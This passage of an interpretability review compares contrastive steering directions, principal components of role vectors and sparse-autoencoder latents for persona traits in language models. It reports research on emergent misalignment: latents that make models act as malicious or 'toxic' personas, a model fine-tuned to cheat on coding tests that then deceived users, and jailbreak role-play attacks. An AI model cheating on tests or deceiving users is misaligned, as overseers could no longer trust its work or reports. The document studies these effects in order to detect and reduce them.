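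Measured stability depends on what changes between runs. Contrastive directions are very stable when researchers only draw new examples of the same kind. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, which covers 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B, directions from 100 pairs of examples mostly had cosines above 0.9 with the direction from 500 pairs. The smaller sets came from the larger one, so the agreement is somewhat higher than it would be on fresh data.

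Changing the calculation or the judge also tends to change the direction very little. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared the difference between means with the direction that a logistic regression classifier learned from the same data. The average cosines were between 0.94 and 0.99 for compassion in two models and honesty in Llama, but only 0.80 for honesty in Qwen. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues replaced the language model that filtered and scored the responses, the new directions for the same four traits had cosines of at least 0.93 with the old ones.

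### Different wordings of the same contrast

Directions from the same method agree much less when the prompts are reworded. Noël wrote six ways to announce an evaluation and six ways to present a prompt as ordinary use, wrapped them around the same task texts, and computed a direction for each of the 36 combinations in ten models. Two directions from the same combination but separate halves of the tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different combinations had a cosine of 0.3749, an angle of about 68 degrees. A single task was enough to recover a combination's direction with a cosine of 0.9925, so using more tasks would not have made the directions from different wordings more similar.

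Noël also divided the variance in these directions by its source. About 27 percent was common to all the wordings, 40 percent was specific to the evaluation wording and 32 percent to the wording of ordinary use. These shares imply a cosine of about 0.27 between directions with neither wording in common. The reported average is higher because some combinations share one of the two. If another method recovered the common part exactly, its cosine with a direction from a single combination would be √0.27, or about 0.52. A researcher who saw only the 0.9995 would expect a maximum near 1 and would wrongly interpret 0.52 as disagreement between the methods.

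Averaging over wordings raises the ceiling on agreement. With *k* unrelated combinations, the common share becomes 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.73/*k*). Five combinations would raise the common share to 0.65 and the ceiling against a perfect second method to about 0.81. Persona researchers often average over five phrasings of an instruction, but phrasings written from one trait description probably differ less than phrasings written by different teams, so some of the specific part is likely to remain after averaging.

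The few direct tests on personas gave results similar to those for evaluation awareness, which is not a persona. Moskvoretskii and colleagues derived directions for evil from character descriptions, dialogues and stories, and the cosines between these directions were below 0.5 in two models. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compares seven kinds of prompt, which differ in whether they include an instruction, worked examples or the answer itself. Cosines between the directions that different prompts gave for the same behaviour ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. The lowest values arose partly because the experimenters recorded activations at the answer for some prompts and just before it for others. Among prompts that all stopped before the answer, the cosines were still only 0.32 to 0.44.

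The same trait name can also cover different behaviors. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, separated two kinds of sycophancy. In the factual kind, the model first corrects a user's false claim and then gives in when the user objects. In the opinion kind, it starts out neutral and ends up endorsing the user's view. The contrastive directions for the two kinds had a cosine of +0.84 in Gemma 3 12B but −0.11 in Llama 3.1 8B. A linear classifier trained on one kind scored at most 0.07 lower on the other in Gemma, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1, but 0.22 to 0.30 lower in Llama. The factual direction also steered Llama rather weakly, and Baez and colleagues think it may partly reflect accidental features of the data. Still, two teams that both extracted a "sycophancy direction" from Llama could get nearly perpendicular results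 because they had tested different kinds of sycophancy.

The direction found for a trait can also depend on which character the model is playing. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, extracts directions for traits such as assertiveness from the default assistant and from the model playing other characters. Directions for the same trait differed consistently between characters, and these differences corresponded to differences in how the directions steered the model and how well they detected the trait. This complicates comparisons with principal components of role vectors, which come from hundreds of characters. Even if both methods work well, a contrastive direction for assertiveness in the assistant could differ from a component because assertiveness has a different direction in other characters.

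### Sparse autoencoders trained more than once

An SAE starts training from random numbers set by a seed, and different seeds can lead to different dictionaries. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their seeds and paired up their latents. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched it to the same counterpart with a cosine of at least 0.7. Only 42 percent of latents were shared in a small model, Pythia 160M, and only 30 percent in a larger dictionary for Llama 3 8B. With nine seeds, about 35 percent of the latents in a Pythia dictionary still had no counterpart in any of the others. Some of these had clear meanings, so an SAE can miss an interpretable latent just because of its seed.

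Later work found higher agreement between SAEs than Paulo and Belrose did. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations and calculated how often each latent of one dictionary reappeared in the others. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75 percent of them. About half of the latents recurred in at least 95 percent of the other dictionaries, and about a tenth in at most 5 percent. The higher agreement need not contradict Paulo and Belrose, because Gerasimov and colleagues used smaller dictionaries and required a match only between decoder vectors.

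Removing the stable latents damaged both the SAE's reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen because unstable latents are active less often. Unstable latents were more likely to respond to surface features such as fragments of words. More training made more of the latents stable, but only up to a point, and about 8 percent were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few of those latents were stable, yet automatic explanations of the latents could still score well. A convincing explanation of a persona latent is therefore poor evidence that a second SAE would learn the same latent.

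Many unstable latents nevertheless belong to a stable group. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the leading directions spanned by one dictionary's unstable latents also accounted well for another's. They reproduced this with artificial data in 32 dimensions, built from 80 features pointing in general directions and 20 lying in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 in almost every run, but an individual latent for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because each SAE divided the plane differently. If a model represents a trait in such a plane, a contrastive direction might lie in that plane without closely matching any latent. In GPT-2, however, the unstable latents spread over the equivalent of about 60 percent of the dimensions. A random direction would have about 60 percent of its squared length inside a subspace of that size, so finding a persona direction there would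 prove little. A convincing test would need a small group of related latents, chosen before the comparison.

Stability also depends on how many latents the SAE may use at once. Lim and colleagues trained three SAEs at each of three settings on the small model Pythia 70M. About 64 percent of latents were stable with 64 active per token, 56 percent with 128, and only 3 percent with 256. Using six statistics from a single training run, they could predict fairly well which latents would recur. The best predictor was how close a latent lay to its nearest neighbours in the dictionary. Latents with closer neighbours were more likely to recur, although the team had expected crowded regions to give each SAE more freedom to choose different directions. Matched latents were also active on largely the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, so the threshold of 0.7 seems to find true counterparts.

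Wang and colleagues' SAE also used 64 active latents per token, but its dictionary was more than 100 times as large as those of Gerasimov and colleagues. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries had less in common. The "toxic persona" latent in Wang and colleagues' SAE has a strong effect and a broad meaning, as stable latents typically do, but establishing whether it recurs would require training a second SAE on the same activations.

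### Principal components with similar variance

Principal component analysis has no random starting point, so the same role vectors always give the same components, apart from their signs. The instability comes from the choice of roles and responses. Suppose the first two components have variances λ₁ and λ₂. The variance along a direction in their plane, at an angle θ from the first component, is

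λ₁ cos²θ + λ₂ sin²θ

If λ₁ and λ₂ are equal, the variance is λ₁ at every angle, so no direction in the plane is a better first component than any other. Lim and colleagues mention that a subspace of two or more dimensions has no unique set of perpendicular axes. PCA chooses one set by variance, and this choice is unreliable when the variances are nearly equal.

For *N* independent, normally distributed vectors, the typical error in the first component's angle within this plane is about

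√(λ₁λ₂) / ((λ₁ − λ₂)√N)

in radians. Take 400 vectors, roughly the number Lu and colleagues had for each model. With variances of 10 and 5, the error is about 4 degrees. With variances of 10 and 9 it is about 27 degrees, and with 10 and 9.5 the formula gives an angle so large that the component's direction within the plane is practically arbitrary. The true errors for role vectors are probably larger, since "fully" and "somewhat" versions of the same role are not independent.

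A low cosine between a contrastive direction and the third principal component may only mean that the third and fourth components have mixed. The researcher can check by measuring how much of the contrastive direction's squared length lies in the plane of both components, since this amount stays the same however the two mix. The first component is less likely to mix with the second if its variance is well above the second's.

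Researchers can estimate a component's self-agreement by splitting the data in half and computing the component on each half, but as with contrastive prompts, the result depends on what they split. Splitting each role's responses would test only whether each role has enough responses to give a reliable average. Splitting the list of roles would test whether the component depends on which characters the researchers included.

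## Comparing contrastive directions with principal components

The Assistant Axis and the first PC of Lu and colleagues' role vectors show the strongest published agreement between a contrastive persona direction and a principal component. Their cosine was above 0.60 at every layer of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and above 0.71 at the middle layer. Some of this agreement follows from the mathematics of PCA and from the choice of roles, so only the rest is evidence about the models.

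### How high the cosine is

At a cosine of 0.60, only 36 percent of the axis's squared length lies along the first principal component. The agreement is still far beyond chance, since in Qwen's 5,120 dimensions a cosine of 0.71 is about 50 standard deviations above zero, the average for random directions.

A stricter baseline is to subtract the average role from each individual role, instead of from the default Assistant, and compare the result with the first PC. The average squared cosine equals the first PC's share of the variance, if roles further from the average count for more. In Gemma, four components explain 70 percent of the variance. The first is the largest, so it explains at least 17.5 percent, and a typical role would have a cosine of at least 0.42 with it, ignoring the sign. The same calculation gives at least 0.30 for Qwen and 0.19 for Llama. The Assistant Axis has cosines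 well above these minimums, but the true baselines could be higher. If the first PC explained 40 percent of Gemma's variance, for example, a typical role would reach 0.63.

Some researchers treat the two directions as one. Beckmann and Butlin describe the Assistant Axis as the first principal component of persona space. Lu and colleagues also called the leading component an "Assistant Axis" in the January 2026 abstract of their paper, but in the ICML abstract later that year they wrote only that they had found such an axis in activation space.

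The difference between the Assistant Axis and the first PC may matter in practice. Lu and colleagues found that steering with either had similar effects, although Qwen invented human life stories more often with the first PC. They also tried stopping activations from falling below a floor along each direction. In both Qwen and Llama, this reduced harmful replies to role-play attacks less with the first PC than with the Assistant Axis. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because they ran the first-PC version on different software that lowered scores by 2 to 3 percent. Still, it suggests that the part of the Assistant Axis outside the first PC contributes to its effect.

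### Agreement across models, lists and training stages

Each model has its own activation space, so a cosine between directions from two models is meaningless. Lu and colleagues instead measured the cosine between each role vector and a component within each model, then correlated these cosines across models. A high correlation means that the roles fall in much the same order along the component in both models. They did the same for the components of their 240 trait vectors.

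| | Roles: Qwen and Llama | Roles: Gemma and the other two | Traits: Qwen and Llama | Traits: Gemma and the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First PC** | above 0.92 | above 0.92 | above 0.81 | 0.93 with Qwen, above 0.81 with Llama |
| **Second PC** | 0.89 | below 0.61 | 0.86 | above 0.70 |
| **Third PC** | 0.56 | near 0 | 0.91 | above 0.72 |

The first role component is nearly the same in all three models, but the third differs widely, and Gemma's has almost nothing in common with the others. For traits, however, Qwen and Llama agree better on the third component than on the second. The components that recur across models therefore depend on whether the researcher starts from roles or traits. All three models received the same prompts and questions, and the same judge sorted their responses, so the correlation of 0.92 partly reflects shared materials.

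The first trait component runs roughly from conscientious to impulsive, although in Llama it is closer to agreeable versus antagonistic. Lu and colleagues see this as further evidence that resemblance to the Assistant is important in the models. Their comparison relies on the names of the traits at each end, which is less precise than measuring cosine similarity.

Another list of traits gave a different first component. In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026), the first PC of 385 trait directions concerned intellectual refinement and competence and explained 37 percent of the variance. The second concerned interpersonal warmth and explained 22 percent. These match two dimensions that psychologists had found in people's judgements of personality. Competence and warmth are both traits of the Assistant, but here they belong to separate components. The study also used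 a different model from Lu and colleagues' three, which may partly explain the difference.

Lu and colleagues also compared Gemma with its base model. They fed the post-trained model's responses to the base model, recorded the base model's activations and repeated the PCA. The first three components had cosines of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with the corresponding components from the post-trained model. They conclude that post-training probably did not create these dimensions. The comparison shows that the two models represent the same text similarly, but it doesn't show that the base model would produce the same range of characters by itself. Both sets of activations would reflect any habits that affected how the post-trained model wrote its roles.

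### Why some of the agreement is guaranteed

Suppose the vectors in a PCA fall into two groups, with a proportion *p* in one and 1 − *p* in the other. The contrastive direction between the groups is the difference between their means, δ.

The overall mean lies on the line between the two group means, at a distance of (1 − *p*)|δ| from the mean of the first group and *p*|δ| from the mean of the second. The group means therefore add this much variance along δ:

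p(1 − p)²|δ|² + (1 − p)p²|δ|² = p(1 − p)|δ|²

The remaining variance comes from differences within the groups. If *W* is the average covariance matrix within the groups, which records how the vectors vary around their own group's mean, the total covariance matrix is

Σ = W + p(1 − p)δδᵀ

For any direction *u* of length 1, this means that

variance along u = within-group variance along u + p(1 − p)(δ · u)²

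The first PC is the direction with the most variance, so it turns towards δ as the last term grows. *Automatic sparse PCA for high-dimensional data* (2022) gives the same formula and proves that the angle between the first PC and δ shrinks to zero as |δ|² becomes large compared with the variance within each group. The contrastive direction and the first PC must therefore agree when the two groups are well separated, whatever distinguishes them, even if one group only wrote longer replies.

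A two-dimensional example shows how the first PC can depend on the proportions. Let the within-group variance be 1 along the first axis and 4 along the second, and let δ point along the first axis. The variance along the second axis is then 4 whatever the proportions, and the first PC lies along whichever axis has more variance.

| Share of the smaller group (*p*) | Length of δ | Variance along the first axis | Cosine between the first PC and δ |
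|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 + 0.25 × 4 = 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 1 + 0.25 × 36 = 10 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 6 | 1 + 0.0475 × 36 = 2.71 | 0 |

The last two rows describe the same two groups, with the same difference between them, in different proportions. For a difference of length 6, the first PC switches axes when the smaller group passes about 9 percent of the total. In a list of 275 roles, increasing the number of villains from 25 to 26 would change the cosine from 0 to 1 without any change in the model.

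The switch is this sudden only because δ is exactly perpendicular to the direction of greatest within-group variance. If δ has the same length but lies at 45 degrees to both axes, the cosine is 0.99 at *p* = 0.5 and 0.86 at *p* = 0.05. Even with the smaller group left out, the cosine is 0.71, because the direction of greatest variance in the remaining group lies at 45 degrees to δ. A cosine of 0.71 can therefore arise without any contribution from the group difference.

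### When principal components miss the contrast

The same formula explains how the two methods can disagree. Chang (1983), in *On Using Principal Components before Separating a Mixture*, proved that the components with the most variance do not necessarily separate two groups best. In one of Chang's examples, the components with the largest and smallest variance held most of the information that separated the groups.

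In *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, Im and Li (2025) compared steering vectors for seven behaviours in a small Llama chat model. One of their PCA methods computes the difference within each pair of responses and takes the first PC of those differences. If every pair differed by the same vector, the mean difference would equal that vector, but the PCA would find nothing because the differences would not vary. In their data on corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, the two kinds of response differed in a direction nearly perpendicular to the first PC. Steering with the mean difference gave the corrigible answer 90 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for the first PC of the differences. The same problem may explain some of the low cosines, from −0.54 to +0.32, that Venkatesh and Kurapath found between contrastive directions and PCs from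 prompt pairs. Lu and colleagues' PCA avoids it by using the variation between role vectors instead of between paired differences.

The sign of a principal component (PC) is arbitrary, so a PC can seem to disagree with a mean difference more than it does. In *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection for Modulation*, Malik and ElSherief (2026) steered two models with mean differences and with the first PC of the differences, for six "personas" that included writing in Chinese, using emoji and refusing requests. In Llama 3 8B, steering against the Chinese persona lowered the persona's score by 51.3 percent with the mean difference but raised it by 63.6 percent with the first PC. Steering in the positive direction with the first PC lowered the score, so reversing the PC's sign would largely remove the conflict. Reversing the sign would not help for refusal, because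 its score rose when they steered in either direction along the first PC.

Malik and ElSherief argue that a persona occupies several dimensions. They train a classifier to detect the persona, remove the direction it uses, and repeat until a new classifier does no better than chance. If they are right, a mean difference and a principal component could capture different parts of the same persona.

### What went into the role analysis

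Lu and colleagues left the default Assistant out of their PCA and located it on the components afterwards. Its share in the formula was therefore zero, so it could not have shifted the first PC towards itself.

However, the PCA did include a similar contrast, because it used both "fully role-playing" vectors and "somewhat role-playing" ones, which came from responses in which the model still identified as an AI. The difference between these two groups probably points in much the same direction as the axis, since in both cases the model identifies as an AI on one side and not on the other.

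The sizes of the two groups would have given this difference a lot of weight. Each of the 275 roles could contribute at most one vector of each kind, so Gemma's 448 vectors must include at least 173 of each, Qwen's 463 at least 188 and Llama's 377 at least 102. The factor *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when the groups are equal, was therefore at least 95 percent of its maximum in Gemma and Qwen and at least 79 percent in Llama. How far this turned the first PC towards the Assistant Axis also depends on the distance between the groups, which could be small compared with the differences between roles.

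The type of role may strengthen the effect. Lu and colleagues observed that models usually kept their AI identity when playing roles close to the Assistant, such as a lawyer or a debugger. If the "somewhat" vectors come disproportionately from professional roles, the contrast between professional and fantastical characters overlaps with the contrast between admitting and not admitting to being an AI. A PCA of the "fully" vectors alone would show how much the first PC depends on the contrast in admitting to being an AI. The trait vectors weren't divided into "somewhat" and "fully" classes but had a similar first component, which suggests that this contrast isn't essential.

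### Personas chosen for the contrast

In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) came much closer to guaranteeing agreement. For deception, they chose eight deceptive personas, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a fact checker. For sycophancy, they chose five sycophantic personas and five that readily disagree. They recorded a small Llama model playing each persona, then computed a contrastive direction and principal components from the persona vectors. For both traits, the first principal component cleanly separated the harmful personas from the harmless ones.

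Mahadik and Skapars used the labels to choose the personas, although they call the PCA unsupervised because the calculation itself doesn't use them. The eight-to-seven split gives a *p*(1 − *p*) of 0.249, almost the maximum of 0.25. They also chose personas related to a single behaviour, so that behaviour was likely to be the main difference between them. The clean separation shows that the model distinguishes the two groups, but not that honesty would be its main dimension across a wider range of characters.

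A test on other data is more informative. Mahadik and Skapars applied the directions, without further training, to five deception datasets and five sycophancy datasets. The contrastive direction and the first PC transferred more consistently than the later PCs. Neither calculation used these datasets, so the formula does not guarantee this result. But the two directions' successes are not independent, since both directions came from the same few persona vectors.

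Mahadik and Skapars also trained classifiers on the activations' positions along the first three PCs. For most pairs of datasets, a classifier trained this way on one dataset did better on the other than a classifier trained on full activations, though it sometimes did worse on new examples from its own dataset. A classifier with only three inputs has fewer opportunities to learn a dataset's quirks, so any small set of directions might have a similar advantage. They therefore also tried random directions and the datasets' own principal components, and they conclude that persona vectors are a useful basis for such classifiers. They leave open whether the clusters of behaviour they found are distinct persona states in the model or artifacts of how they built the axes.

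### A second recipe for the Assistant

In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) extracted Assistant Axes from Qwen 3 32B in 31 languages. They also used Chen and colleagues' contrastive method to compute a persona vector for the assistant character, which had a cosine similarity of 0.831 with Lu and colleagues' published axis.

This is weaker confirmation than it seems. Yoo and colleagues represented the opposite of the assistant with five roles chosen at random from the far end of the Assistant Axis, so subtracting those roles from the assistant gives a direction that points partly along the axis. Both directions are also contrastive, so their cosine similarity is not evidence that contrastive directions agree with principal components.

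The study is more useful for measuring how stable the axis is. An English axis built from 30 of Lu and colleagues' roles and 50 of their questions had a cosine of 0.964 with the published axis, and the axes from two separate English runs had a cosine of 0.969 with each other. Sampling noise in the axis therefore cannot explain why its cosine with the first principal component is so far below 1.

Changing the language had a much larger effect. Axes in the other 30 languages had a mean cosine of 0.743 with the English axis, ranging from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. Two Swahili runs had a cosine of 0.886 with each other, and correcting for noise in both languages would raise Swahili's 0.378 only to about 0.41. On average, translating the prompts and questions changed the contrastive direction about as much as the axis differed from the first PC in English (cosine at least 0.71).

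### Evidence that the formula cannot produce

The choice of roles can make the difference between consultants and ghosts the largest source of variation, but whether the default Assistant falls near the consultants depends on the models' responses. In the three models Lu and colleagues studied, the default lay almost at one end of the first PC, near the consultants, and well inside the range of roles on the next nine. The first PC could partly reflect style rather than character, though, because the Assistant and a consultant both tend to write plain, informative prose, while a ghost or a bard writes theatrically.

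The result does not hold in Llama 3.1 70B, where Lu and colleagues found that the first PC did not clearly separate Assistant-like roles from the others and the default activation did not lie at one end. This is a good reason not to equate the Assistant Axis with the first PC in general. It also shows that the procedure does not automatically produce agreement, which makes the agreement in the other three models more informative.

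In three models, the default Assistant lies near the professional end of the direction along which the roles chosen by Lu and colleagues differ most. The full range of characters the models can play may differ most along another direction. Researchers could test how much the first PC depends on the choice of roles by repeating the PCA with different proportions of professional, fantastical and villainous roles. If its direction stayed nearly the same, its agreement with the Assistant Axis would depend on the list much less than it could under the formula.

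## Comparing sparse autoencoder latents with the other two directions

SAE latents match contrastive directions much less closely than the Assistant Axis matches the first PC. In two direct comparisons, latents that control misalignment had cosines of about 0.08 to 0.18 with a contrastive direction. Yet steering an aligned model with some of these latents makes it malicious, so a low cosine does not show that either method missed the persona.

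### The toxic persona latent and its companions

The "toxic persona" latent that Wang and colleagues found is most active in web text on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chat logs, it is most active on jailbreaks and passages users had flagged as offensive. To find out whether the latent responds to a character or to jailbreaks in general, they measured its activity on 15,000 jailbreak prompts and 15,000 ordinary instructions. Its peak activity distinguished jailbreaks that describe a transgressive character from ordinary instructions with a score of 0.96, and from other jailbreaks with a score of 0.93, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Steering GPT-4o with the latent made it answer like a comically evil character. When asked to design a religion, for example, it proposed one based on fear and ritual sacrifice.

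The increase in the latent's activity after fine-tuning also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in Wang and colleagues' set. This was partly expected, because they had chosen their candidate latents by how much they rose in nine of those misaligned models. Models not used in that selection provide better evidence. When the team mixed good and bad training examples, the latent rose substantially with only 5 percent bad data, while the misalignment score stayed at zero. Misaligned answers appeared at 25 percent bad data for health advice and 75 percent for code. The latent also rose in a GPT-4o model fine-tuned to cheat on coding tests, which scored zero on the main misalignment test but deceived users more often. Its activity stayed fairly low in models fine-tuned on human-written data, whose few misaligned answers seemed to come from incoherence.

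Of the other nine latents, "sarcastic advice", "sarcasm/satire" and "sarcasm in fiction" are the most closely related to sarcasm. "What not to do", "understatement" and "scathing review" are less closely related, and the remaining three respond to fiction or first-person narrative. The decoder vectors of all ten are more similar to one another than those of random latents, but they are not equivalent. The three main sarcasm latents and "what not to do" have the most similar vectors.

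The latents also have different effects. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona latent made it recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, while steering with the "sarcasm/satire" latent produced factual errors. Obviously bad advice tended to activate the sarcasm latents, and subtly bad advice tended to activate "understatement". No fine-tuned model's pattern of bad behaviour matched the pattern from any single latent, so a contrastive direction computed from such a model's answers would probably mix several latents.

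A follow-up, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025), examines the latents whose activation falls during fine-tuning. The latent that fell most is active at the start of every assistant message. Adding it to the misaligned models brought misalignment and incoherence below 1 percent. Steering towards it produced clear, neutral, practical advice, and steering away from it produced whimsical and abstract answers. This resembles the contrast between consultants and bards on Lu and colleagues' first principal component.

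Many of the latents that restored good behaviour when added did little harm when subtracted. A contrastive direction cannot represent this asymmetry, because it puts evil and its opposite at the two ends of one line. If an evil direction were the toxic latent minus an equally weighted, perpendicular assistant latent, it would match neither exactly, with a cosine of 0.71 with the toxic latent and −0.71 with the assistant latent.

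### The same search in open models

Vetter and colleagues repeated the search in four openly available models, using SAEs that other teams had trained. Latents for jailbreak characters, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became more active in all four. The table shows each model's misalignment rate when steered with its most effective latent, with incoherence kept to at most 10 percent, and its rates after fine-tuning on bad medical, legal or security advice.

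| Model | Most effective latent | Rate under steering | Rates after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma 3 27B** | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62% | 25–35% |
| **Gemma 2 9B** | Prescriptive gender morality | 35% | 17–28% |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | Propagandistic praise | 25% | 23–27% |
| **Qwen 2.5 7B** | Machiavellian strategist | 16% | 21–27% |

Vetter and colleagues liken the Gemma 3 latent to Wang and colleagues' toxic persona, but the most effective latents in the other models have quite different labels. In Gemma 2, the three strongest latents produced three kinds of misaligned answer to the same prompt: a declaration of world rule, a lecture on how men and women should behave, and a call to mass mobilization. So misalignment in these models doesn't seem to depend on a single villainous persona.

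The latents that best cause misalignment are not always the best at removing it. Subtracting the top latents in Qwen and Gemma 2 failed to realign misaligned models across the three subject areas. In Llama, adding a latent for the assistant's statements about its role cut the medical model's misalignment rate from 22.9 to 1.7 percent. This fits OpenAI's result that losing the assistant character contributes to misalignment separately from gaining a malicious one.

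### Two direct comparisons

Arditi and Chen (2025), in *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, compared latents with a direction that contrasts two models instead of two prompts. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on bad medical advice, recorded each model's activations just before it answered a set of medical questions, and subtracted the original model's mean from the fine-tuned model's mean. They computed the cosine between this difference and the decoder vector of each of 131,072 latents. From the 200 latents that had shifted most, they picked ten per model that seemed relevant to misalignment.

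The ten cosines ranged from 0.079 to 0.134 in Llama and from 0.077 to 0.141 in Qwen. The best match in a random dictionary of the same size would reach about 0.08 in either model, so the lowest value alone would be unremarkable. But a random dictionary would contain, on average, less than one latent at or above that value, and each model had at least ten. Real activations are uneven, so the true chance level could be higher.

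The cosines also predicted the latents' effects poorly. Vetter and colleagues used the same SAEs for Llama and Qwen, and three of their four effective Llama latents were among those Arditi and Chen had reported. The most effective one, "propagandistic praise", had a cosine of only 0.088 with Arditi and Chen's difference, lower than the cosines of six of the other nine latents. The overlap between the two sets of latents shows that two selection procedures can choose the same latents from one dictionary, but not that a second dictionary would contain them.

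The ten Llama latents would together account for about 11 percent of the difference's squared length if they were perpendicular, and probably less if they overlap. Removing them from the model still reduced misalignment considerably, though not to zero. Much of the remaining difference may therefore have little to do with misalignment. Arditi and Chen were surprised that the same latents also rose, by a smaller amount, in a model fine-tuned on good medical advice, so even the latents they chose partly reflect fine-tuning in general.

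*Delta-Crosscoder* comes closer to testing persona vectors. A crosscoder is an SAE variant that learns one dictionary for two versions of a model, with separate decoder vectors for each. The researchers trained theirs to emphasize differences between the versions. In Qwen 2.5 7B fine-tuned on risky financial advice, it produced one latent that controls misalignment and another that controls refusal. They then computed an evil persona vector with Chen and colleagues' method. Of all the latents, the misalignment latent matched this vector best, with cosines of 0.171 for a "toxic persona" and 0.175 for a "refusal persona". The best match among random latents would be about 0.07.

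The paper assigns both figures to the misalignment latent but describes only one persona vector, the one for evil, so the second figure may belong to the refusal latent instead. Neither reading supports a specific match with evil. If one latent matches a toxic persona and a refusing persona equally well, it may represent something they share, such as the presence of a harmful request. The same applies to the evil vector if it matches a toxic latent and a refusal latent equally well.

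### How to read a low cosine

A contrastive direction could have a low cosine with a latent because it is a sum of many latents. Suppose *d*₁ to *dₖ* are perpendicular decoder vectors of length 1, and the contrastive direction contains them all in equal amounts:

v = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ) / √k

Dividing by √*k* gives *v* a length of 1. Its cosine with each latent is then 1/√*k*, because the other latents contribute nothing to the dot product. A cosine of 0.41 would fit a sum of six latents, and 0.17 would fit about thirty-four. The squared cosines still add up to 1 when the weights are unequal. So if the largest cosine is *c*, the sum must include at least 1/*c*² latents.

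There is some reason to expect an evil vector to be such a sum, since its prompts elicit several kinds of evil and Wang and colleagues' latents divide bad behaviour quite finely. But the formula converts any cosine into a number of parts, even when the two directions only weakly resemble each other, so getting thirty-four from it is not evidence that thirty-four parts exist.

*Delta-Crosscoder* proposes the opposite explanation. It contrasts its values with cosines approaching 0.4 in earlier work, without naming a source, and suggests that its latent is broader than the earlier latents because the latent combines several misaligned behaviours. The same arithmetic applies if the latent is the sum and the evil vector resembles only one of its parts.

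A larger dictionary could help distinguish these explanations. When the researchers increased theirs to about 114,000 latents, the one or two dominant latents split into about six, each tied to a different harmful behaviour. Suppose the original latent is an equal sum of six perpendicular parts. If the evil vector resembles only one of them, its cosine with that part should be about 0.42 (0.17 × √6). If it resembles all six equally, its cosine with each should be about 0.07 (0.17 / √6).

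Real latents are not exactly perpendicular, and this matters a great deal for sums of many parts. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) measured the cosine between each latent and its nearest neighbour in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. The cosines were well above those for random vectors, although few were extremely high. If every pair of latents in an equal sum has a cosine of *r*, the sum's cosine with each latent satisfies

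cosine² = r + (1 − r)/k

With *r* = 0.1, the cosine stays above 0.31 however many latents are in the sum. It can fall to 0.17 only if *r* is below about 0.03. So if the evil vector were an equal sum of closely related latents, like Wang and colleagues' group of sarcasm latents, its cosine with each of them should be higher than 0.17. The vector could still be a sum of nearly unrelated latents, but then many of those latents might concern style or subject matter instead of evil.

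Latents can be similar in other ways even when the cosine between their decoder vectors is low. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) compares latents by their decoder vectors, the inputs that activate them and their effects on the output. It proves that decoder vectors and activating inputs can vary independently, even when the SAE reconstructs activations perfectly. A latent could therefore be active on exactly the responses used to build a persona vector and still have a decoder vector that points in a different direction.

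To test whether the evil vector is a sum of latents, a researcher could choose a group of latents by their activating texts, before looking at any cosines, and measure the share of the vector's squared length that lies in the space they span. The share would be 100 percent for thirty-four perpendicular latents that made up the whole vector, and about 1 percent for thirty-four random latents in Qwen's 3,584 dimensions. Choosing the latents by their cosines would inflate the share, because the thirty-four best matches in a random dictionary of 18,000 would already reach about 10 percent. The researcher should also try the same group on the vector for an unrelated trait, because the group might account equally well for any contrast between two styles of response. If the group contains the parts of the evil vector that change the model's behavior, steering with the rest of the vector should have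 little effect.

### Decomposing a steering vector

The more obvious approach of feeding the contrastive direction into the SAE to see which latents become active gives misleading results. In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) ran an SAE on a corrigibility direction from Gemma 2 2B and on a vector of zeros, which contains no information, and got nearly identical results. The most active latent had a value of 95 for the corrigibility direction and 89 for the zero vector, and four of the top five latents were the same.

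This happened because an SAE's encoder is trained on whole activations, and its constant offsets cancel the large component that all activations share. A contrastive direction lacks that component, so the offsets activate latents by themselves. Scaling up the direction does not restore the component.

Requiring latent activations to be non-negative causes a second problem. About half of the latents active on the corrigibility prompts were more active on the negative prompts than on the positive ones, so they should contribute negatively to the difference. A standard SAE sets these contributions to zero and can also activate a wrong latent in their place. For example, one latent that was strongly active on the negative prompts had a cosine of −0.82 with another that was rarely active on either set. Because the corrigibility direction pointed away from the first latent, it pointed towards the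 second, and the SAE activated the second.

Arditi and Chen, and *Delta-Crosscoder*, avoided the encoder by comparing directions with decoder vectors, but they reported only latents with positive cosines. An evil vector should also have negative cosines with latents for the assistant character, which a list of the best positive matches would omit.

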